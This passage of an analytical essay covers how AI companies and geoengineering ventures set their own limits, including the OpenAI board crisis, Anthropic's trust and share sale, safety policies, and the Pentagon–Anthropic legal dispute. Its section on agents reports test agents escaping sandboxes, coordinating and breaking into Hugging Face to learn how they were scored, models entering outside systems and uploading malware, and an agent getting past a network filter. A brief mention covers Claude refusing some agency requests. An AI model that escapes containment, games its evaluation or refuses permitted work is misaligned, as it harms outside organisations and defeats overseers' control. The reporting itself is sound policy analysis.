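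Canadian officers searched the project company's offices in 2013, and the company removed George as a director soon afterwards. No known prosecution followed. No one could show whether the iron had increased the salmon catch or stored any carbon for long. Later in 2013, countries in a treaty on dumping at sea agreed on binding rules for such projects, but too few have ratified the rules for them to take effect.

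### Balloons and a venture-funded particle

Other ventures want to reflect sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur dioxide formed droplets high in the atmosphere that cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a time. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons in Mexico, each holding a few grams of the gas, without asking permission. He had no instruments to check whether they had burst at the right height. His company, Make Sunsets, has since launched more balloons in the United States and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them.

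The amounts Make Sunsets releases are far too small to affect the climate, so the company is reckless mainly in claiming a right to act on everyone's behalf. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where. Make Sunsets may run out of money before a regulator stops it. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

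Stardust Solutions has far more money and wants to cool the whole planet. Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had worked on nuclear physics for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million from investors. It is developing a reflective particle to replace sulphur dioxide and equipment to release and track the particle from aircraft. It hopes to sell the system to governments.

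Stardust says it does not plan to deploy the technology itself and would leave that decision to governments (Infostart's *Klímavédelem*, 2026). Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, also said it would hold no outdoor tests until specific rules existed, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026). A few days earlier, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) had reported that the first tests could begin in April. Yedvab's statement is better evidence of the company's policy than the IO+ report, but the company can change that policy at any time.

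In April 2026 Stardust had still not said what its particle was made of. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels complained that nobody knew what the company intended to put into the stratosphere for profit. Yedvab promised to publish the details within months. Holly Jean Buck, who has written a book on geoengineering, found little new in the company's published principles. Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell, thinks a for-profit company should not be developing a global thermostat.

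Stardust's commercial interest is a more serious objection than its secrecy, which the company can end by publishing. It will earn money only if governments decide to cool the planet, so its investors have a stake in that decision even if the company leaves it to others. A government that started would also find it hard to stop, because if the flights suddenly ended after particles had masked decades of warming, much of that warming would arrive within years. Governments that relied on a single supplier would therefore be under strong pressure to keep it in business.

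No treaty clearly settles who may decide on climate engineering. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed to avoid it on a large scale, but the agreement is not binding, it allows small experiments, and the United States never joined the convention. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage. In November 2026, Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders, unlike the biologists' meeting at Asilomar, which admitted journalists.

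### Restraint, recklessness and the state

| Case | Who decided | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | Two research teams; then two journals | Funded the work; advised on publication; later cut off money |
| Horsepox | Tonix and a university team | Did not intervene; likely customers for a smallpox vaccine |
| Edited babies | He Jiankui | Imprisoned him, then tightened the law |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists in the field, who called for restraint | Had funded some of the early work |
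| Ocean iron | George and a village-owned company | The village lent the money; Canada investigated |
| Make Sunsets | Its founders | Mexico announced a ban; a US agency asked questions |
| Stardust | Its founders and investors | Intended customers |

States funded research in two of these seven cases, not counting the village's loan, and were possible customers in two more. A state punished the decision-maker in only one case. States had the most influence where researchers needed public funding, as in the early years of genetic engineering. China's courts, by contrast, could act against He Jiankui only after the babies had been born.

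Privately funded work was not consistently more reckless than publicly funded work. The H5N1 experiments were publicly funded and probably carried a greater risk of mass death than anything George or Iseman did. The mirror-life scientists showed the clearest restraint, but the work they gave up was years from success. He Jiankui and Iseman ignored objections that they knew about or could easily have found, and neither needed a funder who would have asked about those objections.

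The unilateralist's curse, the risk that one of many people able to act alone will do something harmful, is a reason for governments to act early, while few people have the means. Few people yet have the means to make mirror bacteria or to cool the planet, which needs fleets of special aircraft. Many people can already order custom DNA, so governments have to control it through the suppliers. They can't do the same for software that anyone can copy, such as PGP or an AI model that its developer lets people download.

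## 2010 to 2026: AI companies that write their own limits

The developers of the most capable AI models usually keep the models on their own computers and sell access, so they can change or withdraw a model after release, which Zimmermann could not do with PGP. They also decide what to build, how to test it and when it is safe enough to sell. Most have published limits on those decisions, which they can usually rewrite.

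Three founders started the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. When Google bought it in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders later asked for a more independent legal status, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down after years of talks.

### Why universities fell behind

Universities produced most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, according to Stanford University's yearly AI Index. In 2022 companies produced 32 such models and universities produced three. According to the 2026 edition, companies produced more than 90 percent of 2025's notable frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

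Cost explains most of this. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's answers. By the Index's estimate, the computing for the first transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cost less than $1,000 in 2017. The estimate is about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. By November 2026 Anthropic had made long-term commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That is about a hundred times the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research.

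Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer stop them. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Publication also lets independent researchers examine a model without asking the company, and frees customers from relying on a single supplier. But it creates the problem known as the unilateralist's curse: when thousands of people can each act alone, it is more likely that at least one will misjudge the risks and cause harm.

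### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion. The non-profit's directors still had the final say, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

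On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples and told Microsoft only just before the announcement. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. One of the four directors, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, also signed the threat. The employees had money at stake too, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

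In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft had real authority. The board might have kept more support if it had explained itself. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so it was also poorly informed about the company it controlled.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety. The episode shows that a board has little power over a company whose staff can leave together for a richer employer. Because the dismissal was not over safety, it does not show what would have happened if the directors had tried to block a dangerous model.

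### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control over the company. Former employees and charities objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the part of the plan that would have ended the non-profit's control.

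It completed a different restructuring that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the cap on returns disappeared. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The attorneys general let the change go ahead on several conditions:

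- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may observe.
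- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Voters elect both attorneys general, so people outside the company gained some control over its structure, but not over its models. The power to halt a release was also formally stronger than any power the old board had used. But at the time of the restructuring, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a risky release, the foundation's directors, who were nearly all the same people, would have to overrule it.

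### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

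Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to illustrate public benefit corporation status in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations against the price. However, the law does more to permit such a refusal than to require one. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors directly for striking the wrong balance, not the other people the company affects.

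Anthropic added a second check, a trust with a special share that lets it elect company directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms. Zinner reports that one of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

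The trust generally elects a majority of the seven directors, but it has limited control over the seventh. Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace the three directors they elect alone. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders control most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Boston 25 News reports the founders will probably control. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees would lose by four votes to three.

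Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so she helps decide whether the independent trustees can replace the deciding director. Nasdaq rules normally keep executives off such committees, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The trust could also lose its powers. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks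 more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

The seven founders vote through a company of their own, which holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Any four founders can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If they cannot agree, the vote generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses some time after fewer than three eligible founders remain, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, and the trust would then have the most influence on the board.

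| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Choose the company's directors | The foundation, for every seat | The trust for three seats; shareholders, led by the founders, for three; the trust and the nominating committee together for one |
| Halt a release for safety | Management, the company's board or the foundation's safety committee | Management or the company's board; the trust can only try to change the board |
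| Choose the people who oversee the board | The foundation's own directors | The trustees |
| Hold the overseers to their promises | The two attorneys general | No comparable public official |

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It sold more shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, and expected to net about $117 billion from the two sales. Five of the seven buyers already sold it chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their supply contracts give them other rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

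Ordinary investors gained little control. Their shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders if the founders vote together, and they have no say over the trust's directors. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* warns that owning part of Anthropic is different from controlling it.

They gained more as a forum in Bovens's sense. A listed company must publish regular accounts, and investors can sue it for misleading them. Gadinis expects investors' questions to be about as effective as the formal checks. Delaware law also makes it easier to enforce a listed company's duty to balance profit against the public interest. Shareholders can sue over that duty if they hold $2 million worth of stock, whereas in an unlisted company they need 2 percent, which at Anthropic's recent valuations would have cost tens of billions of dollars. Such a lawsuit would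 still be hard to win, because courts give directors wide discretion.

Before the sale, an opinion article in Common Dreams called for postponing it and warned that it would make a slowdown harder. Anthropic had to pay for most of its computing even if it didn't use it, and once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would have a stake in defeating any proposed slowdown. The article also raised a version of the judgment-proof problem, since investors can lose only what they put in.

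The figures only partly support the argument about pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. Revenue for the previous three months was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year. But the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the sale added about $117 billion. Either sum would cover the year's commitments even with no revenue, so the company can afford to pause in the short term. Its commitments over the following decade are much larger, and it can meet them only if it keeps growing.

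### How a safety policy works

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, and other AI companies soon wrote similar ones. They try to settle in advance what a company will do if its models become dangerous:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, the point at which a model would have that capability.
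3. It tests its models against the threshold during development and before release.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards, for example stronger protection against theft of the weights and filters that block dangerous requests.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits.

Anthropic took the fourth step in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. This was a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

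The fifth step, pausing training, is the expensive one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes the 2023 policy as stating that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards. According to one critic, employees repeatedly told him that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, whose crew had orders to ignore him, Anthropic could change its policy without asking anyone outside the company.

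In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The company no longer promised to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

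Kaplan may be right that a pause by one company would leave the field to less careful ones. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise could only have mattered when Anthropic had something to lose by stopping, and the revision removed it in most of those cases.

### Promises kept and broken

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models before release and to protect the models' weights. The researchers broke each commitment down into specific actions, looked for public evidence of each action and averaged the results. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, with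 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. The study measures what outsiders can verify, so the companies may have kept more promises than it could find, but leaving the public unable to check is still a failure of accountability.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute has an interest in low grades, though the experts set them.

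Individual cases are easier to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received close to that share. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul.

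### Agents in other people's computers

An AI agent is a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had apparently been trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

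Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model had also uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and the software ran on 15 computers.

Neither company had to prove to an inspector beforehand that its test environment was secure. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, alongside independent reports by METR and the research group Redwood Research. But it was slow to tell Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until officials know about an intrusion, they cannot check what it exposed or warn people whose records might be at risk.

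### Pauses in the second half of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would suspend other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that gave them access to tools. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests.

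OpenAI gave up something valuable each time, since its competitors kept selling and training. The training pauses are weaker evidence of precaution, because they came after agents had got into outside systems. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the model had failed an internal test and the public would probably not have known of the failure if OpenAI had released the model.

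Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

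This was closer to real precaution than OpenAI's training pauses, but outsiders know of it mainly from Amodei. Nobody has published the original schedule, and some large training runs start late for ordinary technical reasons. The company could also use the idle chips to serve customers, so it may have lost less than six weeks' worth of computing. Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access like that of employees, who could in principle confirm such a claim. thezvi doubts that they have received all the access the promise implied, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

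Amodei also announced an experimental wait of 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, its researchers will not use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. The aim is to leave people some time between generations. Otherwise AI systems might come to design their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, faster than anyone could check them.

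The two-week wait is short. A company that trained such a model every four months would spend about 12 percent of each cycle waiting, and its researchers could keep using the previous model. The wait conflicts with the plan Anthropic gave investors. As thezvi reads the share filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of that plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### The race to the top

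Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that considers AI dangerous can still have reason to build it, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. He says a careful company at the front can raise standards everywhere, because others copy its research and compete for the same staff. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

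Some evidence supports this. OpenAI published a policy with capability thresholds three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed the next spring. OpenAI also matched the promise on embedded evaluators within days. Amodei's account of the recruits is harder to weigh because he has the most reason to believe it.

thezvi replies that Anthropic runs two races at once. By building ever more capable models it pushes its competitors to hurry, and he considers even its best safety practice far below what the danger requires. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can pull others upwards from second place, though with less force. That concession weakens the case for staying in front.

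Companies can copy weaker limits as easily as stronger ones. OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor does, and Anthropic's 2026 revision makes stopping depend on how far ahead the company is. If every developer writes such a clause, the least careful company able to keep up will set the standard for all of them. Good intentions do not solve this, because each developer can honestly say that it would stop if the others did. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a line that thezvi quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

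A company's leaders may also come to treat their own success as a public good. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and argues that both present their companies as indispensable to a good future while answering to no electorate. An executive who believes their company is indispensable will find it hard to see any pause as responsible if it would make the company lose its lead.

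Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic had faced one such test earlier in 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models.

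## 2026: the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Eight months later the department declared the company a risk to national security. They disagreed over whether a company that sells AI to the armed forces may restrict lawful military uses of it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

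### What Anthropic sold and what it held back

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After an 18-month review, the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret work. Anthropic's terms gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers had, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development among the permitted uses. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

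Anthropic could not police these exclusions. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model already running on military systems.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

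Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The break in February

The talks soured after an Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to RedState. Michael cited the question as a reason for distrust. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object, and Michael could not point to any attempt to stop the operation.

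Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labelling it a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

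On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

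OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence about the deal's safeguards.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

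### Two laws with different tests

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the relevant wording of the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
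| Who ruled | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court in San Francisco | Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson, federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, Hegseth also had to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

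### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to guard against covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a military system. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

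Much of the evidence about the government's motive came from its own documents. A four-page memo by Michael was the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term was enough to justify the label. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same exclusions for two years while it vetted and praised the company. Hegseth threatened the label only after the dispute became public. Lin also considered it significant that officials had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer and more capable model.

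The government's procedure was poor too. Anthropic had no chance to answer the charges beforehand. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would do but did not explain which ones he had considered, although the law required him to. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She accepted that it could buy AI from whomever it liked.

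### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

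In September Katsas, joined by Rao, decided the case largely on the word "manipulate" in section 4713. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

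The majority also accepted Hegseth's wish for a clean break, since reviewing every military system that used Claude would have been slow and expensive. The majority rejected the speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon had, after all, done business with Anthropic during the years when the company was publicly advocating for AI safety.

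Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and she argued that it should cover only similar conduct, meaning subversion or deception. Otherwise, in her view, a contractor that openly enforced a lawful limit would have to give in to the defense secretary or risk being labelled a threat to national security. She did not believe Congress had intended this, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

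An example from the National Law Review supports Henderson's reading. On the majority's reading, a software provider that can cut off customers who do not pay could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. Her reading avoids this result and gives effect to the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

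### How far the rulings conflict

The two readings of the statutes are compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the statute she interpreted required an adversary and the one it interpreted did not.

The findings on speech are harder to reconcile, because the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same negotiation. Lin, however, was judging more government actions than the D.C. Circuit, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Concern about the reliability of weapons cannot explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The appeals court reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, which is easier to explain without assuming the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

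They also concentrated on different technical risks. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company showed in Lin's court that it had no way to do so, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Katsas worried that a model Anthropic had trained to refuse some tasks might "fail to engage" when a defence system needed it.

Something like this had happened at a civilian agency in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so it could probably find most such refusals in advance, but it could not test every situation that might arise in a war. The majority's concern was therefore reasonable, though it applies to some degree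 to every AI supplier, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

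In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other work.

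### The case for the state

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should be made by officials who are accountable to voters. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts set limits on both. Amodei answers to a board that Anthropic's founders and trustees largely choose. Amodei himself has written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. DuPont made plutonium for the Manhattan Project but had no say over the bomb, and few people would have wanted its directors to choose the targets.

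Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use, but a captain whose ship was two minutes from being reached by hostile drones would still have no time to call the company. If ten suppliers each wrote their own exclusions, officers would also have to keep track of ten policies.

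Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

### The case for the supplier

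Anthropic can reply that it knows better than its customer how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise set a maximum speed without taking command of the air force. Amodei presented the exclusion of autonomous weapons as a judgement about how current models fail, not about how the Pentagon should run its operations.

The argument for excluding mass surveillance is different, namely that "lawful" is too weak a limit when the law is out of date. An agency might lawfully obtain location records, camera footage and purchase lists, but until recently it could not have paid enough analysts to combine them for millions of people. An AI model might do this cheaply, without Congress ever having voted on whether it should. Programmers made a similar point about email in the 1990s. The weakness of the argument is that an outdated law is a reason for Congress to act, and a company's contract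 is a poor substitute because it binds only that company's customers.

Punishing a supplier for refusing also affects other suppliers. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the others did not raise such concerns. If raising them can cost a company billions of dollars, fewer will do so, and the Pentagon will end up with the suppliers least likely to warn it of a danger. In the case before Lin, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

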